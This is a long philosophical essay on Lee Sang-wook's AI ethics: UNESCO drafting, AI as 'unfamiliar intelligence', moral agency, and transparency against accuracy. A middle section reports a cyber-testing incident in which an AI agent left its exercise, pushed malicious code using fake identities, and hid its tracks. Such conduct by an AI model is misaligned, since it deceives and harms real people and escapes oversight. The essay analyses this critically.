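# Lee Sang-wook on AI, responsibility and the philosophy of science

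## Lee Sang-wook's work and what Lee means by AI ethics

Lee Sang-wook (이상욱, or Sang Wook Yi in most English-language publications) is a South Korean philosopher of science and a professor of philosophy at Hanyang University in Seoul, with a joint appointment in artificial intelligence. In 2020 he was one of the 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which member states adopted in November 2021. In his work on AI, Lee examines what machine learning models are, how far anyone must be able to explain their results, who is responsible for the harm they cause, and whether an AI could ever be responsible itself.

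Some of the posts listed in biographical notes on Lee have ended. He was president of the Korean Society for Philosophy of Science from 2021 to 2023. In 2018 he joined the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a body of outside experts that advises UNESCO. UNESCO's *Composition of the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge* (2024) gives his term as 2018 to 2025, so his membership should have ended by the end of last year. His Hanyang professorship is tenured. In *AI 시대를 위한 초학제적 문해력*, the slides for an October 2024 talk on AI literacy, Lee (2024) also signed as director of Hanyang's HY Center, which works on the ethics, law and policy of science and technology.

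Lee has also long been involved in technology assessment, the structured study of a new technology's likely effects on society. Korean law has required such assessments since 2003, and the Korea Institute of Science & Technology Evaluation and Planning (KISTEP) runs them. Lee has taken part in them and has become one of their critics. *Greatest benefit of AI is the human-machine collaboration* (2020), an interview with the Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that does similar work, introduces him as a former chair and committee member at KISTEP.

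### What a philosopher of science has to do with machine learning

Philosophy of science studies how the sciences come to know things. Much of it concerns models, which are simplified representations that leave out most of reality but are still useful, such as a set of equations for a planet's orbit. Philosophers ask how we can learn something true from a model we know to be false in its details, and what evidence would justify relying on it. They also ask whether predicting an event is the same as explaining it. In the standard example, a falling barometer predicts a storm quite well but doesn't explain it, because a drop in air pressure causes both.

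Machine learning raises these questions in a practical form. A programmer who uses it doesn't write out the rules the software will follow. Instead, the software adjusts many numerical settings until its outputs fit a set of examples, producing a model whose contents nobody chose. Such a model may pick out tumours on a scan very accurately while offering nothing that a doctor would recognise as a theory of tumours. Doctors then have to decide whether its success at one hospital is evidence that it will work at another, where the scanners and patients differ, and whether its accuracy is reason enough to operate. UNESCO's *First version of a draft text of a recommendation on the ethics* (2020) notes that AI has implications for "our concepts of scientific understanding and explanation", and for how people use scientific knowledge to make decisions.

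### The word 윤리

Lee often begins with how a Korean word divides things up. In an early essay, *‘과학기술’인가, ‘과학’과 ‘기술’인가?*, Lee asks whether 과학기술, the everyday Korean compound for "science and technology", names one thing or two. He observes that Galileo, Darwin and Newton all needed an engineer's skill to devise their observations and experiments, though most people think they can tell a scientist from an engineer.

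Lee also objects to how people debating AI ethics in Korea understand the word 윤리 (*yulli*, "ethics"). In his Korean commentary on the UNESCO Recommendation, published by the Korean National Commission for UNESCO, he says they take it to mean personal right and wrong. Someone who understands the word that way will suppose that AI ethics consists of telling developers to be decent and users to behave, and that there is nothing left to discuss once nobody is misbehaving.

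Lee uses two Korean controversies as examples. One involved Hwang Woo-suk, a scientist at Seoul National University, who announced in 2004 and 2005 that his team had obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos. The university's investigators found that the team had fabricated its data, and the journal *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006. This case involves ethics in the narrow sense, because fabrication is wrong whoever does it, and once the facts were established, nobody had to weigh one good thing against another.

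The debate over stem-cell research itself was a different matter, although it centred on the same laboratories. Even if every researcher in Korea had been honest, the country would still have had to decide whether scientists may destroy human embryos to obtain cells that might one day treat disease. Decent people worry about embryos, about patients, and often about both. Such a debate eventually needs rules on which embryos may be used, up to what stage and with whose consent, and a body to license and inspect the work.

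Lee wants "AI ethics" to be understood on the model of the stem-cell debate. A society holds several values that conflict with one another. Ethics, in his broad sense, means balancing those values and building institutions that can maintain the balance. Sorting good people from evil ones is a small part of it. This is Lee's own argument, and he doesn't present it as something the UNESCO experts agreed on.

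A case in the Rathenau interview shows why the difference matters for AI. The Korean government had started a research project on using AI against teenage delinquency. The engineers doing the research collected data on how teenagers ate, slept and exercised and where they spent their time. One option they arrived at was to minimise the hours that teenagers are awake after midnight, on the assumption that those who stay up late are more likely to break the law. Nobody applied the results. Lee objected first that the link between late nights and crime was a common-sense hunch that needed proper social research behind it. His second objection was about values. An AI can optimise only after somebody has chosen which variable to optimise, and in a social problem, he said, that decision is "also about political and social choices". These problems could arise without anyone on the project being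 dishonest, so an ethics of personal conduct would not have identified them.

He gave the same interviewer a national example of conflicting values. Many Koreans resent the way American technology companies collect their data and give little back, which is a reason to want international rules. But Korean start-ups are expanding into South-east Asia, Europe and South America, where strict rules would bind them as well as Google. Lee had heard delegates from Bangladesh, Singapore, the Philippines and Japan describe a similar predicament at a UNESCO consultation. On institutions, he pointed to Korea's habit of public consultation, which grew out of the democratic uprisings of the 1980s and 1990s. In 2008 up to a million people gathered in Seoul to protest against imports of American beef, and the government eventually allowed the imports with restrictions. Lee said officials aren't always happy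 to consult the public, but they know there can be consequences if they don't.

The broad concept has a problem, because "balancing" isn't a neutral description of every moral dispute, as Lee's own example shows. Someone who believes that destroying an embryo is killing a person sees the embryo's life as a limit on what anyone may do, not as one value to set against the hope of a cure. Anyone who proposes a balance has already rejected that view. Human rights raise the same difficulty. The May 2020 draft requires the development and use of AI to be "consistent and compliant with international human rights law", but a right offers little protection if it gives way whenever enough people stand to benefit. The broad concept therefore needs to distinguish values that a society may trade against one another from those that limit such trades. This objection applies less to the half of Lee's view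 that concerns institutions, since people who can't agree on whether something is a weight or a limit still have to live under some rule that somebody has to write.

The complaint about Korean usage may also be out of date, at least among officials. The government's current principles, 관계부처 합동's *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), which the ministries concerned issued jointly on 21 August, use 윤리 to mean common values and principles that everyone should uphold in developing and using AI. The preface raises concerns about individuals who rely too much on AI, but also about fair payment for the creative works that AI systems learn from, changes in employment, and disinformation that threatens democratic decisions. It even describes one task as balancing continued innovation against the burden on the environment and future generations. That is close to what Lee was asking for. However, this is evidence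 of how ministries write, and ordinary conversation may well not have changed.

### How the UNESCO Recommendation came about

UNESCO's General Conference, which includes all the member states, ordered the text in November 2019. The drafting group (officially the Ad Hoc Expert Group) formed in March 2020, with four experts from each of six world regions. They met online because of the pandemic, worked from the end of March to the beginning of May, and produced a first draft dated 15 May 2020. UNESCO put this draft out for consultation in June and July. One of its affiliated research centres hosted a regional consultation and helped compile the feedback from the others, according to IRCAI's *AI and Ethics*. The drafting group finished its revised draft in September. Governments then negotiated the wording, and the General Conference adopted the UNESCO Recommendation on 23 November 2021, the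 date printed in UNESCO's *人工智能伦理问题建议书* (2022), the Chinese edition of the final text.

Lee has said that when the experts couldn't settle a dispute, they set it aside for later and recorded any dissent in the minutes. That is a sensible way to write a long document in a few months, but it makes the drafts an uncertain guide to what any one member believed, because an omission may mean only that the group ran out of time to agree. One of Lee's own priorities was to broaden the technical mindset of engineers, the habit of mind behind the delinquency project. He found that none of the other 23 experts regarded this as urgent, although they recognised the problem when he raised it.

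Several terms that Lee relies on come from these drafts. The experts declined to give a single definition of AI, reasoning that any definition would have to change with the technology. They described AI systems as technologies that process information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour", typically with some learning, perception, prediction, planning or control. Lee uses his own phrase, "unfamiliar AI", to stress how little the process behind the resemblance is like human thought. He reads "system" broadly, to include the technology and the people, data and institutions through which it has effects. A system's life cycle runs from research and design through deployment and use to disassembly. An AI actor is any person or organisation with an active role in that cycle, including users as well as developers.

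The draft also separates values from principles. Values, such as human dignity or protection of the environment, are broad statements of what is good, and principles make them specific enough for policy-makers to act on. Neither is law, but the experts thought both could guide conduct where the law is unclear or legislators haven't caught up with the technology. This fits Lee's broad concept of ethics fairly well, because ethics in this sense comes before legislation and helps to shape it, which rules about personal decency would hardly do.

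Three years after the UNESCO Recommendation was adopted, Lee (2024) called it the most comprehensive international document on AI ethics up to 2021 in *유네스코 「인공지능 윤리 권고」 이행을 위한 한국의 ‘준비도 평가’*, a policy brief for the Korean National Commission for UNESCO. He considered earlier texts from the European Union and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, closer to declarations of principle. He singled out the Recommendation's attention to the whole life cycle of AI, its inclusion of diversity and flourishing ecosystems among its values, and its demand that users and officials learn about AI along with engineers. He conceded that the last demand could have looked excessive in 2021, but a year later ChatGPT appeared and ordinary people had to cope with its made-up answers. Lee helped to write the Recommendation, and some of his praise for it is hard to check. For instance, he gives no count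 to support his statement that diversity now comes up more often than transparency or explainability in discussions of AI ethics.

The brief is more useful on the problems governments had putting AI ethics into practice. During the consultation, many agreed with the draft but said they lacked the money or administrative capacity to carry it out. Some didn't know how to turn its principles into policies that would suit their own country. UNESCO responded in 2023 with two instruments. The ethical impact assessment examines how a particular AI system affects people and society. The readiness assessment examines the state, including which ministry is in charge of AI and whether citizens learn that an automated system is making decisions about them. It covers 30 indicators, from data protection law to computing capacity.

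By August 2024, four countries, Brazil, Chile, Morocco and Senegal, had completed the readiness assessment, and 51 more had begun. Lee considered only the Netherlands among them technologically advanced. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and Korea had not taken part. Lee expected them to keep staying out, since a country with its own AI strategy may find the assessment a nuisance, particularly if the findings contradict that strategy. He also saw no pressing reason for Korea to take part, given how much it had already done on its own. He may be right about Korea, but the pattern is a problem for anyone who thinks that ethics means building institutions, because UNESCO's help was going mostly to countries that use AI systems built elsewhere, while the states where the largest developers work were assessing themselves.

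### Lee's texts

Lee's arguments about AI are available at length in a few places. The fullest is the commentary on the UNESCO Recommendation, which analyses the drafts of May and September 2020. Those drafts differ from the text that governments adopted. The 2024 brief deals with the adopted text, and Lee also gives his views in the Rathenau interview. Only the titles of his other works are public. ScholarWorks, Hanyang's research repository, lists four from 2024 and 2025 without abstracts, including "Living with Unfamiliar Intelligence: AI and Posthumanism" and "From Model to Governance: Towards the Extended Philosophy of Science". Its page for *과학철학*, the Korean journal of philosophy of science, lists a 2015 article by Lee whose title refers to philosophical issues in climate science.

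## 2018 to 2021: AI as an unfamiliar intelligence, and whether it can be responsible

Lee was already writing about "unfamiliar AI" (낯선 인공지능) in 2018, in his chapter 「인간, 낯선 인공지능과 마주하다」 ("Humans come face to face with unfamiliar AI") for *인공지능의 존재론* ("The Ontology of Artificial Intelligence"), a collection edited by Lee Jung-won. He explained his reasoning in his 2021 commentary on the UNESCO Recommendation, and talks he gave in December 2024 and July 2025 still had "unfamiliar intelligence" in their titles. On his account, AI works differently from human thought and has no intentions or awareness.

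Other Korean philosophers use the phrase too. In the slides *인공지능의 위협과 도전*, Shin Sang-kyu (2024) observes that people today have no experience of living beside an intellectual equal. His example of such an equal is the Neanderthals, who he says disappeared about 30,000 years ago. Lee has made the same comparison, though it makes AI sound less strange than he thinks it is. Neanderthals got hungry and frightened, so early humans could have guessed a good deal about them by imagining being in their position. If Lee is right, it is a mistake to try to understand an AI this way.

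Shin also quotes the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says it is easy to make ChatGPT produce the words "nice to meet you", but ChatGPT isn't pleased to meet anyone. Chiang concludes that it isn't using language, because it has no intention of conveying a feeling, and he doubts that AI is really intelligent. Lee agrees that it has no such intention, but he is willing to call AI an intelligence as long as it is described as "unfamiliar".

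### The watch and the watchmaker

Lee's argument starts with William Paley, an English clergyman who in 1802 imagined finding a watch on a heath. The parts of a watch work together so well that anyone who examined them would conclude that someone had made it. Paley thought the eye must have had a maker too, because it is at least as well suited to seeing as a watch is to telling the time.

Darwin showed that this second inference was unsafe. Animals vary, and their offspring inherit some of the variations. If those that see slightly better leave more offspring, eyes can develop over many generations without anyone planning them. Lee applies the lesson to AI. Because something can look designed without having a designer, an AI's output doesn't prove that the AI intended anything. People who read a fluent answer tend to infer a mind that meant it, much as Paley inferred a maker from the eye.

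The comparison is fairly good. Training changes a model's settings in small steps that each reduce its errors a little. Like natural selection, it is a simple process that keeps what works and can produce something very elaborate.

However, the argument only removes a reason to believe that AI has intentions, without showing that AI lacks them. Natural selection has no mind, yet it produced human beings, who do have intentions, so a mindless training process might conceivably do the same. To conclude that AI has no intentions, Lee needs another premise about what intending requires, such as consciousness or a body with needs of its own. Either would be enough, but both are far more controversial than anything he takes from Darwin.

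Lee's main example is the "Next Rembrandt", a portrait that a Dutch team unveiled in 2016. Software had analysed 346 of Rembrandt's paintings, and the team used the results to print a new picture in his style, with raised layers of ink to imitate brushstrokes. Lee argues that the intentions and plans belonged to the engineers, though a viewer can easily feel that something wanted to paint the face. The engineers decided to make a portrait and chose a typical Rembrandt subject, a bearded man in his thirties in dark clothes, a collar and a hat. The software calculated how Rembrandt would probably have painted such a man's eyes and nose.

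Unlike the eye, the portrait did have designers, so Paley would have been right about it. A viewer who senses an intention behind it is wrong only about whose it was. Lee's answer therefore depends on people having done the planning, as they clearly had in 2016. This is less clear with the AI agents of 2026, which receive a goal from someone and work out the steps themselves.

### What a model learns from data

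In Lee's account, a model finds patterns in data, and its predictions hold only if those patterns continue. A bank might, for example, train a model on ten years of loans, all made while interest rates were low. The model may predict repayment very well until rates rise and borrowers with spotless records start missing payments.

This reliance on past patterns raises the problem of induction. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. Replying that it always has assumes what needs to be justified. The connection to Hume is an interpretation, and Lee's account doesn't depend on it, but it exposes a weakness in that account. Hume's problem affects people as much as machines. A doctor who expects an antibiotic to work tomorrow also relies on the past, so the need for patterns to continue can't be what makes AI unfamiliar.

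A better candidate is that people often have some idea why a pattern holds, so they can tell when it is about to stop holding. A loan officer knows that higher repayments squeeze household budgets, even if no rate rise appears in the bank's records. Whether a model has learned anything comparable has to be settled for each model, which is hard while so much of how it works remains obscure. Saying that a model only finds patterns doesn't settle it, since an understanding of household budgets might also be learned from patterns in enough data.

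In *인공지능과 인간의 실존적 위험* (2020), a paper on AI and existential risk, Lee argued that developers should worry less about a future superintelligence and more about "practical risks", meaning harms that AI already causes or probably will soon. His leading example is discrimination. Sometimes the training data misrepresent the population, which better sampling might fix. But data can also accurately represent a society, including prejudices built up over generations. A model trained on the records of a firm that rarely promoted women will predict, perhaps correctly, that the firm will continue to do so, and more accurate statistics won't fix that. Lee wanted developers to respect established values such as justice and the reduction of inequality, and also to help redefine human values more inclusively. He thought this work should start at once, whether or not AI was improving exponentially.

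### Whether an AI can deceive

Two examples in the commentary concern feelings. In one, a user comes to regard a chatbot as a friend, and in the other, a personnel AI sympathises with employees and then dismisses them. A human manager who did this would be a hypocrite. But philosophers usually define deceiving someone as intending them to believe something false, and Lee holds that an AI intends nothing. He concludes that AI cannot deceive, and that users who think it cares about them are deceiving themselves.

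The personnel case is hard to reconcile with what Lee says about the Rembrandt. If the plans for the portrait belonged to the engineers, then the plan to soften up staff before dismissing them belongs to the employer, or to whoever sold the employer the software. A company that installs consoling phrases so that people will leave quietly does intend them to believe something false. It has used an AI to deceive them, so they haven't deceived themselves.

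Someone who believes a chatbot is a friend is better described as self-deceived, as long as the company behind the chatbot hasn't designed it to encourage that belief. The description also depends on what exactly the user believes. Choi Yun-bin and Jang Dae-ik (2022), who ran experiments on how people judge AI decisions in hiring, medicine and law, distinguish between people's perception that an AI can act and their perception that it can feel. An employee who thinks the personnel AI can end her job is right, but she would be wrong to think that it feels sorry.

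Lee's claim about deception has since had a much harder test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives advanced models hacking challenges on simulated networks to find out how dangerous they could be. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs of one such challenge across seven models. AISI had left the agents connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 runs, an agent went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

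In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

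Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI concluded that deception "emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". Mistakes in the set-up contributed, because in some runs the prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no solution existed within the rules. But it behaved the same way in other runs where it had all the instructions it needed. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic's separate study of the transcripts, counted nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

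Whether this refutes Lee depends on whether "deceive" refers to behaviour or to intention. Some orchids look and smell so much like female wasps that males try to mate with them and carry off the pollen. Orchids intend nothing, but biologists call this deception because the resemblance evolved by misleading the males. Darwin's theory explains it without any intention to deceive. Lee relies on the same theory to explain the eye without a designer, so he can hardly ignore the orchid. An AI can certainly deceive in this behavioural sense, and Mythos 5 tried to.

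The idea that users deceive themselves doesn't fit the case either. If the maintainer had fallen for the fake accounts, the agent's manufactured evidence would have led the maintainer to think that several people wanted the code approved. The maintainer wouldn't have been projecting feelings onto a machine, and might not have known that a machine was involved.

Intention is more difficult. Unlike an orchid, which can't change its flower when a wasp gets suspicious, Mythos 5 concealed what it had done when someone questioned it. People rely heavily on such flexibility when they attribute intentions to one another. Functionalist philosophers think an intention is just an internal state that represents a goal and steers behaviour towards it. On their view, Mythos 5 may well have intended to deceive. Someone who thinks intention requires awareness can accept every fact in AISI's report and still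 say it didn't. Further incidents of the same kind won't resolve this, because the two sides disagree about what an intention is.

The agent may have believed it was in a simulation, with no real person to deceive. In August AISI couldn't say how far this was true. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran replicas of the original test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds for this. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. AISI (2026) added that telling the model its target was a real, uninvolved person didn't lower the rate of attacks. A mistaken belief that the setting was simulated therefore explains rather little of the behaviour.

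These results give some support to the word "unfamiliar". When a person says that an act would hurt someone and then does it anyway, others call it weakness of will or hypocrisy and roughly understand what is going on. It isn't obvious that either description fits Mythos 5, whose answers to direct questions may have surprisingly little to do with its actions during a task. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. If the models were reacting to the test, their restraint is no better evidence of good intentions than a chatbot's expressions of sympathy are.

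The incident doesn't refute Lee's premise, because behaviour alone doesn't prove conscious intent, but the conclusion that AI cannot deceive is too strong. The incident also complicates his treatment of the Rembrandt. AISI's staff chose the goal, but none of them planned the fake identities, so the plan was either the model's or nobody's. Deception by an AI agent is now a practical risk by the definition in Lee's 2020 paper, because it has happened.

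### Whether an AI could be a moral agent

If no human made the plan, it's natural to ask whether the AI could be responsible for it. The drafting group disagreed about this in 2020. A minority wanted to leave room for AI to have some moral or institutional status, and the lawyers opposed them. Lee doesn't say in the commentary which side he took. The subject was already controversial in Europe. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested that the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", and more than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea. A common fear was that manufacturers would avoid liability by shifting it to a machine with no money and nothing to lose. Governments eventually sided with the lawyers. Under the text they adopted, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states should not give AI systems legal personality, and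 ultimate responsibility must always lie with people or with existing kinds of legal person, such as companies.

Lee had published his own approach a year before the drafting began, in *인공지능의 도덕적 행위자로서의 가능성* (2019), a paper on whether AI could be a moral agent. He divides the issues into "easy problems" and "difficult problems" and uses self-driving cars to show the difference. If such a car kills a pedestrian, a society can decide who pays compensation and what records the car must keep without deciding whether the car itself did wrong. Questions about compensation and records seem to be easy problems, though "easy" is relative and they may take years of argument. Whether the car could be guilty, as a human driver could, looks like a difficult problem.

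For the easy problems, Lee recommends extending ethical intuitions and legal frameworks that people already accept. His model is the history of the legal person, the concept that allows a company to own property or go to court. American courts, for example, had long doubted that a company could commit a crime, since it had no mind to form an intention. In 1909 the US Supreme Court extended criminal liability to a railway company, upholding its conviction by attributing its agents' acts and intentions to the company.

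Lee then argues that the difficult problems don't need a separate solution, because societies will gradually construct one as their answers to easy problems accumulate. He considers the objection that the two kinds of problem are too intertwined for this to work. A critic might say, for instance, that nobody can fairly decide how to treat the car after a crash without first knowing whether it can be at fault. Lee replies that the critic imagines a solution arriving all at once from a principle, whereas people find solutions through a long social process.

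This is persuasive for questions that a society can settle by adopting a rule. A company is a legal person once courts and legislatures treat it as one. But moral agency may be different. If it depends on being able to understand why killing a pedestrian is wrong, then a century of insurance cases won't give that ability to a car that lacks it. The company is also an awkward model because the railway had employees whose intentions the court could attribute to it, while no employee had a matching intention behind the fake accounts of Mythos 5.

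The strategy of starting with easy problems still has some practical merit. Lee Jae-bok (2022), in *유교적 인공지능 윤리를 위한 시론*, applies the same division to Confucian ethics, after finding that Confucian scholars had mostly treated AI as a threat and tried to defend humanity's special standing against it. One of his easy problems is moral bias in AI, and he distinguishes making an AI moral from making its behaviour moral. Developers can improve its behaviour while philosophers argue about whether an AI could ever be moral.

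Kant held that all rational beings belong to the moral community, which might seem to include any AI as intelligent as a person. Lee Byeong-deok (이병덕, 2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Be a Member of the Moral Community?*, argues that AI doesn't belong, because moral norms apply only to beings with the rational capacity to follow or violate them, and AI lacks it. He also argues that norms need sanctions, which work by damaging the interests of whoever breaks the rule, and that an AI has no genuine self-interest to damage. He doubts, too, that AI would pass the philosopher Robert Sparrow's "Turing Triage Test", in which a hospital in a power failure can sustain either a patient or an AI, but not both. The AI passes if choosing between them is as serious a dilemma as choosing between two patients.

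Mythos 5 complicates the claim about capacity, because it could state that an attack would harm real people and then carry one out. A Kantian can answer that this only violates the norm outwardly, and that real wrongdoing involves grasping the norm as a reason and choosing against it. The point about sanctions seems weaker. No punishment can deter a fanatic who doesn't care what happens to him, but people still think he is bound by morality and blame him when he kills.

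Both the triage test and the 2020 dispute mix responsibility with moral status, the standing of a being whose interests count. Philosophers usually assume that anything responsible for its acts also has moral status, though many animals have moral status without being responsible for what they do. Jang (2023), in *Can AI Systems Be Moral Agents Without Being Moral Patients?*, suggests that AI could be an exception, qualifying as a moral agent long before anyone could wrong it. A society might then blame an AI for deceiving someone and still do nothing wrong by deleting it.

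Shin Sang-kyu takes almost the opposite approach to moral status from the Kantian's. In *인공지능의 도덕적 지위와 관계론적 접근* (2019), Shin describes the standard view as realism, which holds that a robot's moral status depends on whether it actually has emotions or consciousness. Shin prefers the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh's relational view, in which moral status grows out of people's everyday dealings with a being, before science or philosophy has classified it. If people's relationships with robots deepen, the robots' status may change too, as part of a new way of living.

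The relational view seems to make status depend on being noticed. This is a problem because societies have refused to have any decent relationship with slaves or outcasts, whose interests still counted. A realist can explain why those societies were wrong. Shin needs to be able to explain it too, and can't do so by appealing to everyday practice when that practice is at fault.

Lee's position is somewhere between the two. He reasons like a realist about the chatbot friend, holding that the user is mistaken because the chatbot has no feelings. For Shin, the same attachment might be the beginning of a moral relationship. Lee's 2019 paper is closer to Shin on responsibility, since it allows an answer to develop over time through social practice. He can consistently hold both views if responsibility doesn't require a mind, as is already true of companies' legal responsibility. But a company can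 pay a fine, and the people who run it can feel ashamed. Lee would have to explain what it would mean to hold an AI responsible when it owns nothing and, on his own account, isn't aware of having done anything.

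## 2020 to 2021: how much explanation an AI owes

If an AI can't answer for what it does, people have to answer for it, and they can hardly do that for a machine they neither understand nor control. This is one reason for human-centredness, the demand that human values, rights and control come first in the development and use of AI. Few people object to this general demand. In his commentary on the UNESCO Recommendation, Lee argues that it requires neither the ability to intervene at every step of an AI's operation nor a complete understanding of that operation, though some people interpret it that way.

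On intervention, he replies that people automate a task so that they needn't intervene at each step. A telephone company may use software to route calls around a damaged cable, and calls would drop if an engineer had to approve every change of route. The company can still control the software by restricting what it may do, checking the results and keeping a way to switch it off. These controls work less well for an AI agent that picks its own steps, because a restriction written in advance covers only what somebody thought of. Mythos 5, for example, created fake identities that nobody had planned.

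### Semi-transparency

Lee argues that deep learning is semi-transparent (반투명), meaning that people can understand it only in part. Deep learning is machine learning that passes data through many layers of simple calculations. Its makers know how a model works overall and which variables change its results. But they can't trace every cause of a particular result, because each result depends on a huge number of settings that mean little on their own. An engineer could print out every setting in a model that reads scans and still be unable to explain why it flagged one patient and not another.

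Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, notes that an algorithm may be opaque because a company hides it, because outsiders lack the training to follow it, or because even its engineers can't express its calculations in terms people find meaningful. Semi-transparency is a problem of the last kind, so a company that could explain its model but prefers not to can't use Lee's argument as an excuse.

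Semi-transparency also comes in degrees. If a loan model uses 20 variables, it is informative to know that income and missed payments change the result most. A scan may have a million pixels, and a doctor learns much less from a list of the influential ones.

Lee's ethical argument starts from the claim that semi-transparent models often perform better than models people can fully follow. In medicine or network control, performance affects people's welfare, since a weaker model may miss a tumour or let a network fail. Requiring full transparency everywhere would force hospitals and network operators to use weaker models, which would harm some people, so it can be ethically worse than tolerating some opacity. Lee concludes that society must decide case by case when transparency comes first.

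Because this is an objection to a universal rule, one convincing case is enough. It doesn't show that performance should usually take priority, and Lee doesn't conclude this.

### Privacy, safety and security, but not efficiency

The draft Lee was analysing gave him some support. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the drafting group finished in September 2020, refers to "inevitable trade-offs" among its values and principles. It also accepts that transparency may conflict with principles "such as safety and security". Governments softened this language in the text they adopted, which refers only to possible "tensions" and to a possible need to balance transparency and explainability against "other principles such as privacy, safety and security".

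Efficiency isn't on either list. The words "such as" allow other principles to be added, but none of the ten principles in the adopted text is about efficiency or performance. Under the nearest passage, which is on human oversight, people may choose to rely on AI "for reasons of efficacy" but must keep ultimate responsibility. The passage doesn't specify how much they must be able to explain.

Lee's medical case fits the adopted text fairly easily, because the text defines safety risks as unwanted harms and a missed tumour is certainly one. Whether network control fits depends on what the network is for. It does if the software protects people's safety by keeping emergency calls connected, but not if it only improves efficiency by making films load slightly faster. The adopted wording is more useful than a general appeal to performance, because it requires anyone who wants an opaque model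 to name the harm the model prevents.

Governments also relaxed the language on tracing results. Outcomes and the processes leading to them "should be understandable and traceable" in the September draft, but only "should aim to be" in the final version. A semi-transparent model could meet the final standard but probably not the draft one.

### A hospital with two models

Some invented numbers make Lee's argument easier to test. Suppose a hospital scans 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill. A semi-transparent model finds 90 of the ill patients and a transparent model finds 80. If the hospital insists on transparency, it misses ten more ill patients, which seems hard to justify to them as the ethical choice.

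The hospital then buys a new scanner. The semi-transparent model now finds only 70 of every 100 ill patients, and nobody can see why. If the transparent model still finds 80, the semi-transparent model has gone from finding ten more patients than the transparent one to finding ten fewer.

Which model does better overall depends on how long the fault lasts. If *p* is the share of patients the hospital scans while the fault continues, the semi-transparent model finds on average 90 − 20*p* of every 100 ill patients, which is more than 80 when *p* is below one half. The semi-transparent model may still have been the right choice if the hospital catches the problem within weeks, but probably not if it takes years.

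The hospital can notice the fault without an explanation by comparing the model's results with later diagnoses. This takes time, because patients the model wrongly cleared go home and may not return for months. Explanation matters more for repairing the fault. If staff could see that the model relied on the brightness of the old scanner's images, they could correct the new ones. Engineers might discover this even with a semi-transparent model, by changing the brightness and watching the results, so "nobody can see why" is the worst case.

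The example leaves out the 900 healthy patients. If the transparent model wrongly flagged 45 of them and the semi-transparent one 90 (also invented figures), the latter's ten extra discoveries would come with 45 extra false alarms, some leading to needless biopsies. The example also omits which patients each model misses. A model that finds more illness overall may do worse for women or older people, and a total of 90 would not show this. The example also ignores doctors, who may catch some of either model's mistakes. Most importantly, it assumes that the transparent model is less accurate, and Lee's argument depends on that being true.

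### Does transparency cost accuracy?

The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had attacked this assumption before the UNESCO drafting began. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2019) called it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, a few short rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

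Rudin also argued that such results are to be expected generally, because when many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. A simple model also lets people find and correct errors in the data, which can make the model more accurate. She distrusted the usual compromise, in which developers keep the opaque model and add a second one to explain it. The explanation is wrong wherever the two models disagree, and if they never disagreed, nobody would need the opaque one.

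Rudin and Lee draw nearly opposite conclusions from high stakes. Lee thinks that when lives depend on a model, its performance may matter more than its transparency. Rudin thinks people should build transparent models for those decisions. Her case was strongest for data in tables, where each column already means something, such as a person's age or number of convictions. Images and language are harder, since a single pixel or word doesn't mean much by itself.

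Later evidence supports Lee on language. Gao, Rajaram, Coxon and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models with most connections set to zero. This made it much easier to follow how a model carried out a simple task, but also made the model less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, though the researchers had trouble keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of active connections, far fewer than leading models have. With present methods, then, making a language model easier to understand does reduce its capability, but this has no obvious bearing on models that work from a table of loan applications.

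The best recent medical evidence, though on a slightly different question, comes from a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, reported by Gommers and colleagues (2026) in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software marked suspicious areas for radiologists and gave each image a risk score, which helped determine whether one or two of them read it. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

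This is good evidence that patients can benefit from software whose individual results nobody can fully trace. It also supports Lee's remark about automation, since radiologists saved much of that work by not reading every image twice. But the trial compared screening with and without AI and didn't include a transparent model, so the results can't show that one would have found fewer cancers. A hospital that wants to rely on Lee's argument should compare its preferred model with the best transparent alternative, and Rudin's work is a reason not to assume which will do better.

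### What a patient or a borrower can ask for

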